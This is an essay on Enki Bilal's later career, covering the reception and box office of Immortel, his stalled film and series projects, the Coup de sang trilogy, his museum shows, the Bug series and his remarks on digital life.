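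Some critics thought the mixture worked. Screen Daily found it eerie and otherworldly, and thought it suited Bilal's themes. Its reviewer called the script the film's weak point, crowded with minor characters and details that distract from the main plot. ScreenAnarchy had the same complaint. Bilal had tried to avoid this problem by refusing to reread the albums. Lehman's selection kept the film to 102 minutes, but apparently still included too much material.

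The A.V. Club's review of *Immortal* is the harshest. The reviewer wrote that every frame is good enough for a poster, but called the film "busy, cold, and soulless" and said the scenes follow one another like paintings in a museum. This sounds much like the complaint that Bilal's later comics had become static. The reviewer also called the film brilliant as a technical exercise and noted that detachment is normal in his comics too. Readers can look at a painted panel for as long as it interests them, but a cinema audience has to move on with the film, so the same coldness may do more damage on screen.

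In The Cultural Gutter's *Another Shot at Immortality* (2004), Bilal said that "BDs" (bandes dessinées, or comics) "have more power and depth than cinema; but cinema is spectacle." The article's writer, who met him at a Toronto signing, thought the film was better as spectacle than as drama.

Some reviewers also found the film's future derivative. Screen Daily wrote that it recalled *Blade Runner* and *The Fifth Element*, among other films. French journalists wrote that Bilal had taken his flying taxis from Luc Besson, the director of *The Fifth Element*, though they were already in the Nikopol albums. According to Gravett, Ridley Scott met Bilal in Paris when *Blade Runner* opened there and said that *La Foire aux immortels* had inspired him. Bilal told Paquin that he was pleased when others borrowed from him, and minded only when people then accused him of borrowing.

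Bilal's main answer to the critics was that *Immortel* had found its audience. It sold a million tickets in France and stayed in cinemas from March to October. He blamed much of the remaining hostility on people who could not accept a comics author making films, though he thought there were fewer of them than before. He may have been right about some of the French critics who attacked *Tykho Moon*, but this is a poor explanation for the reviews of *Immortel* quoted here, since most of the reviewers admired his imagination and ScreenAnarchy's wanted to find the albums.

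*Immortel* sold a million tickets, which is a lot for a strange film in English by a director whose previous film had opened on nine screens. But it took only about $7.2 million in cinemas, well short of its budget even before the cinemas kept their share, though this excludes DVD and television sales. It never had a proper cinema release in Britain or the United States.

*Immortal (Ad Vitam)* has a score of 25 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, but this is weak evidence of failure because it comes from only eight reviews. Audiences at the 2004 Fantasia festival in Montreal gave the film a gold medal for the most groundbreaking entry.

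Bilal's own view was close to that of the more sympathetic critics. He told Paquin that digital characters work when people do not notice them too much, or when a figure who is not human still has presence and emotion. He thought the film's police inspector achieved this. But he said he would not use the technique again, because it no longer interested him.

### No fourth feature

Bilal next planned to film *Animal'z*, his 2009 album about survivors on an Earth in upheaval. In 2013 Gravett expected it to be Bilal's fourth feature, but Bilal could not raise the money. In 2019 he told the Festival de Cannes that it was very difficult to make works of imagination in France, where producers preferred comedy or realism. He did not mention the poor takings of *Immortel*, which cannot have helped him find funding.

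By then he was looking to television. He announced that he was working on a film and a series based on *Bug*, and on a separate original series that he would direct himself. He thought a series would let a world like his develop more easily and more deeply. The format also made sense for the Scola script, since four and a half hours is far too long for a film but quite short for a series. He had already told Casemate in 2017 that he approached the *Bug* albums like a television series.

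Animation World Network later reported that another company, Trioscope, would adapt *Le Sommeil du monstre* as a series called *Monster*, with its co-founder Greg Jonkajtys directing and Bilal as an executive producer. Trioscope, the studio behind the Netflix war drama *The Liberator* (2020), films live actors and places them in stylised digital surroundings. Bilal said the technology had finally given him a way to bring the book to the screen. This is consistent with his view of *Immortel*, where the digital people had disappointed him most, since Trioscope uses real actors.

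None of these projects appears to have been released by late 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone is still working on them. *Immortel* remains Bilal's last feature.

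## From Animal'z to Bug, 2009 to the present

*Animal'z* (2009), which Bilal later tried and failed to film, was the first of three albums about a ruined Earth. *Julia & Roem* followed in 2011 and *La Couleur de l'air* in October 2014. The trilogy's name, Coup de sang, is French for a sudden fit of rage, which the books attribute to the planet. Bilal had been thinking about the subject for some time. In Cafébabel's *My cartoons evoke a past out of step with reality*, he says he is drawn to the question of the planet's future and how people will survive and adapt to it.

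### The Coup de sang albums

In *Animal'z*, *Julia & Roem* and *La Couleur de l'air*, continents have shifted and ecosystems have broken down, and the survivors usually travel in pairs because they need help to stay alive. The only loner is Cannibal, an extremely intelligent and terribly lost character whose face readers never see. *Julia & Roem* is a version of *Romeo and Juliet*, which Bilal reread before writing it, and *La Couleur de l'air* brings its three main characters together with Kim and Bacon from *Animal'z*. Bilal told Casemate (2014) that all three albums work like westerns, though he agreed that the last one also has flying whales and houses.

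Bilal knew from the start that the planet would clean up after humanity. In *La Couleur de l'air* it swallows a Ferrari, and he had no sympathy for a car that drives over the ground and pollutes the air. Clouds cut off a zeppelin's solar power, and it sinks until it brushes the treetops and animals climb aboard, including a koala and an alligator. The planet also quotes philosophers, a French radio presenter and Bilal's friend Dan Franck, who co-wrote *Tykho Moon* with him. Bilal saw the quotations as the planet's way of taking people by the hand and reminding them what they used to think.

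At the same time, it wears away the survivors' memories, including their names and their pasts. Even the word "love" is missing from their new society, which offers them a pact of "association" instead. Bilal found this ending ten days before he finished the album. He called it a happy ending with some irony, and wondered whether it was the beginning of a planetary dictatorship. He compared it to utopian political systems that had tried to start again from zero.

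Bilal had recommended "controlled amnesia" for Sarajevo in 1999, but he was much less comfortable with the amnesia that the planet imposes in *La Couleur de l'air*. He told Casemate that the thought of losing his own memory terrified him and that he did not envy his characters at all.

### Too hard to follow?

Readers had already complained that they could not follow *32 décembre*, and the Coup de sang albums did not win them back. When Casemate asked Bilal in 2014 whether his books were still comics, he said perhaps less and less, and that this might lose some readers. He felt he had exhausted the traditional comic, with its neat script, sound effects and verbal tics. Since *Le Sommeil du monstre* he had used fewer pictures and paid more attention to how each one worked with the text.

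Three years later he was more willing to accept the criticism. When the first volume of *Bug* was published, Casemate asked him whether he was taking things a bit far. He said no, but added that people had accused him of that too often over the *Monstre* tetralogy and *Coup de sang*, and that it was true ("C'était vrai"). This time, he said, the subject and its realism kept him in check. He had returned to a more classical way of telling a story and had treated *Bug* as he would a television series, "by filming".

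Bilal was not entirely repentant, though. The interviewers asked whether *Bug* would end with an explanation like the cube-shaped Earth of *Animal'z*. He said he had thought of the cube three weeks before drawing it, as a response to detractors who kept saying that he was showing off and that they understood nothing. He insisted that he was mocking them and not his readers, although his readers had to make sense of the cube too.

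He also defended *Animal'z* to Sert in 2021. Some critics had called him pretentious for abandoning his usual style, and he laughed at them as people terrified that the world might change. This does not quite contradict what he said in 2017, since an artist can be right to change how he draws and still tell a story that is hard to follow. The confusion probably came more from his habit of inventing important parts of the plot shortly before he drew them.

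### Three museums

For *Les Fantômes du Louvre*, shown from December 2012 to March 2013, Bilal photographed works in the Louvre, painted ghosts over the photographs and invented a biography for each ghost. He enjoyed seeing visitors turn part of the museum into a place for reading. In 2013 Gravett still considered him something of an outsider to France's cultural elites, despite two solo shows in Paris that year. Bilal complained to Sert that the art world respected Roy Lichtenstein, who reproduced comics panels, but shunned comics themselves.

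The other show of 2013 was at the Musée des arts et métiers, the Paris museum of technology. Bilal chose about twenty objects from its stores to show with about a hundred of his own works, and turned a jet engine into Nikopol's space capsule. In the press kit, Musée des arts et métiers' *Mécanhumanimal* (2013), he explains that the title joins the mechanical, the human and the animal because machines have borrowed so much from the shapes of bodies. The Musée de l'Homme, the city's anthropology museum, gave him another show from March to June 2022, alongside an exhibition on the limits of humanity with sections such as "I am a cyborg" and "I am a mutant". In Musée de l'Homme's *Carte blanche for Enki Bilal*, he says that "the human, the trans-human, augmented mankind - all this is our future", but not whether he welcomes it.

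### What happens in Bug

The Musée de l'Homme also showed original drawings from *Bug*. The series begins in 2041, when all digital data on Earth, from servers to USB sticks, disappears in an instant and nobody knows why. The electricity still works, but the world is paralysed.

Kameron Obb is returning from Mars, the only survivor of his crew. According to Moors Magazine's *enki bilal bug boek 3*, a Dutch review, a blue alien stung him there. It now lives in his body and gives him access to everything the computers have lost. A blue stain is spreading across his skin. The publisher's summary of Bilal's *Bug. Livre 2* (2019) explains that a "bug" in French is a fault in a computer program, while in English it can also be an insect or a virus, and that both strike the Earth in 2041. In Casemate (2019), Bilal spoke of the computer memory "of 2040", but he was probably rounding.

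Once the authorities find out what Obb is carrying, states, companies, mafias and even private individuals pursue him, according to the summary in Bilal's *Bug. Livre 3* (2022). Obb mainly wants to find his daughter, Gemma.

In the second volume, Junia, who is also contaminated, looks after him and tries to hide the stain with foundation, but the stain absorbs it. According to the collector who owns the original panel and describes the scene on 2DGalleries, the two still address each other formally at this stage.

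In the third volume, governments and protest groups hunt Obb around the world. Unknown kidnappers are holding Gemma, but he manages to communicate with her. The publisher raises the possibility that the data loss was an attack on humanity rather than an accident.

In the fourth volume, Obb begins to go mad. According to the publisher's summary of Bilal's *Bug, T.04* (2025), an evil entity takes over his mind, and only the thought of finding Gemma still connects him to reality. A Paris bookseller's listing for Bilal's *Bug* (2025) describes the entity as "akin to a god".

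The series also has some humour. The cover of the third volume shows Obb with a fighter plane, in an outfit that Gemma compares to a candy-pink rabbit when they meet again. The hero's name led to a joke of sorts. Bilal told Casemate in 2019 that he had no idea why he had chosen it. Christin, who was sitting next to him, suggested Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who named the state after a biblical monster, Leviathan. In Christin's account, the monster both kills its children and protects them. The reference would suit a man on the run from several governments, though it was Christin's idea.

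### Making the series

Bilal started *Bug* with more of a plan than usual. In 2017 he already had in mind the last three pages, which would clear up the mystery, and what would happen in the first ten pages of the second volume. The rest was largely open, and he thought the series might run to two volumes or ten. He said that a publisher would have made a beginner explain the whole story in detail, but that he only had to describe the spirit in which he meant to work.

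He still painted the panels separately, but storytelling now came first, he said, in an album that was "not very spectacular". He worked hard on the dialogue, keeping it short and rereading it until it sounded to him like music. He sometimes suspected that his first version had been better than the corrected one.

Casterman published the first volume of *Bug* in late 2017, the second on 17 April 2019, the third in 2022 and the fourth on 29 October 2025. In the first two volumes, Obb does not understand the power his memory gives him. Bilal told *Casemate* that he had let the situation "infuse", and that Obb would have to get moving in the third.

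The first four volumes of *Bug* took eight years to come out, and the long gaps make the story harder to follow. In *Bug*, a post on the French free-software site LinuxFr, vmagnin (2026) recommends leafing through the earlier volumes whenever a new one appears. He thinks Bilal is at the height of his powers, but admits that over the years he has forgotten the plots of Bilal's books, though he remembers their world and their drawing.

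By 2021 Bilal had settled on five volumes for *Bug*. According to vmagnin, he was working on the fifth and last in February 2026. Bilal has called it "a sort of provisional testament" that will reflect his path through comics.

### Old ideas and new ones

*Bug* contains a great deal from Bilal's earlier books, most obviously the hero's memory. The publisher calls Obb "hypermnesic", a word that also applies to Nike Hatzfeld. Nike remembers his own life, while what Obb has in his head belongs to everyone else, and Bilal said in 2017 that Obb was probably just a relay for it. Neither of them cares much about the power that such a memory might bring. Nike uses his to look for two people he met as a baby, and Obb wants his daughter back.

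The blue stains come from *Tykho Moon*, where they were a curse on a family of dictators. Bilal said in 2017 that the new stains did not seem dangerous, only contagious, and not to everybody. The entity in the fourth volume goes back even further, to *La Foire aux immortels*, in which Horus moved into Nikopol's body and drove him mad.

Bilal told Casemate that in a world like this somebody must have opened the zoos, and that animals would be prowling the cities. He promised to get to them in the second volume, or perhaps the sixth or seventh. Blue moray eels float in the air around Obb. vmagnin interprets Bilal's flying fish as a sign of ecosystems in disorder, a reading that would suit the Coup de sang books particularly well.

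Bilal has always been interested in people who hold power. Choublanc's fascists ran Paris in *La Foire*, and a company ran New York in *Immortel*. But in *Bug* the powerful have lost the information they ruled with, and one man has all of it without having asked for it. vmagnin calls him the last of the tech barons. The thriller has a simple motive because everybody knows what the pursuers want and where it is.

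The future in *Bug* is also closer to the present than most of Bilal's others. Its disaster depends on technology that readers already use, and its teenagers write in phonetic spelling, which Bilal found amusing rather than alarming. The story includes a self-sufficient green apartment building, partly modelled on the Familistère de Guise, a nineteenth-century housing complex for workers in northern France. Bilal imagined people returning to a communal way of life without religion. More than forty years earlier, in *La Ville qui n'existait pas*, he and Christin had sent unemployed workers in the same part of the country to live in a utopia.

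Earlier science fiction had used the same basic premise. vmagnin mentions E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) and René Barjavel's novel *Ravage* (1943), in which electricity disappears. Bilal changes the premise by removing only the data and then putting it in somebody's head.

Bilal has only partly kept his 2017 promise of realism. The pursuit of Obb and the paralysed world are easy to understand, while many readers did not find *32 décembre* so. But a godlike being that takes over the hero's mind sounds much more like the books Bilal said he was moving away from. He had left himself this freedom from the start, telling *Casemate* with relief that the alien protected him from nitpicking by scientists.

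### Bilal on digital life

In 2017, Bilal called the catastrophe in *Bug* "absolutely plausible". He said it could happen tomorrow, though obviously not in the form he had given it, and that he had arranged the story so that he would not have to explain how or why it occurred. The qualification is sensible, because a cyberattack could bring down many networks but would not wipe a USB stick lying in a drawer. His point about dependence does not require the whole disaster to be possible. vmagnin notes that some countries already cut themselves off from the global internet or are cut off from foreign digital services.

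In April 2019 Bilal predicted that the digital and ecological revolutions together would probably lead to a complete break with twentieth-century culture, and to bugs that nobody had yet imagined. On a recent flight back from Athens, over the islands at sunset, the children next to him had pulled down the blinds because the light made it hard to read their screens. He had wanted to tell them to look at the world instead.

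He objects mainly to the speed of the change. He told Sert in 2021 that printing had also been a revolution but had spread gradually, whereas the digital one was almost instantaneous and left anyone who could not keep up feeling excluded. He feared that older people were losing the means to pass their culture on to younger ones, and he thought the change could not be reversed. In his view, young people understood and communicated quickly but superficially, because thinking takes time and concentration.

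Even so, he said in the same conversation that he had confidence in the younger generations, who were "rebooting the system" and demanding urgent action on the environment. It broke his heart that they read less, but he had noticed that they read differently, skimming quickly, and he thought this might be speeding up their intelligence too. Others were sure the young would hit a wall, but he preferred to wait and see. He had adapted a little himself, reading the news online after the kiosk where he bought his morning paper closed and became a rotisserie.

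### Artificial intelligence

Bilal's view of artificial intelligence is less clear. In the interviews of 2017, 2019 and 2021, he talked about data, screens and speed but did not bring up AI. The Musée des arts et métiers mentioned it when announcing a December 2013 talk by Bilal and the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, but the wording was the museum's, not Bilal's.

A research catalogue lists *Intelligence artificielle* (Flammarion, 2018) under the names of Bilal and the computer scientist Laurence Devillers. Its subtitle describes it as an investigation of technologies that are changing people's lives. The catalogue does not specify what Bilal contributed. It could have been an essay, an interview or only pictures, so his name on the book is not evidence of any particular opinion.

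Bilal gave several interviews in 2025. He spoke to Marwan Kahil in February and to the magazine *Le Point* in October, two days after the fourth volume came out. *Le Point* took its headline from his remark that it is not pleasant to show destruction and death. The Belgian magazine *Trends-Tendances* also brought him together with Laurence Mathieu, the head of the computer services company NRB, to discuss the digital future. NRB's notice about the meeting quotes only Mathieu, who said that the digital world and the world of art were not so far apart.
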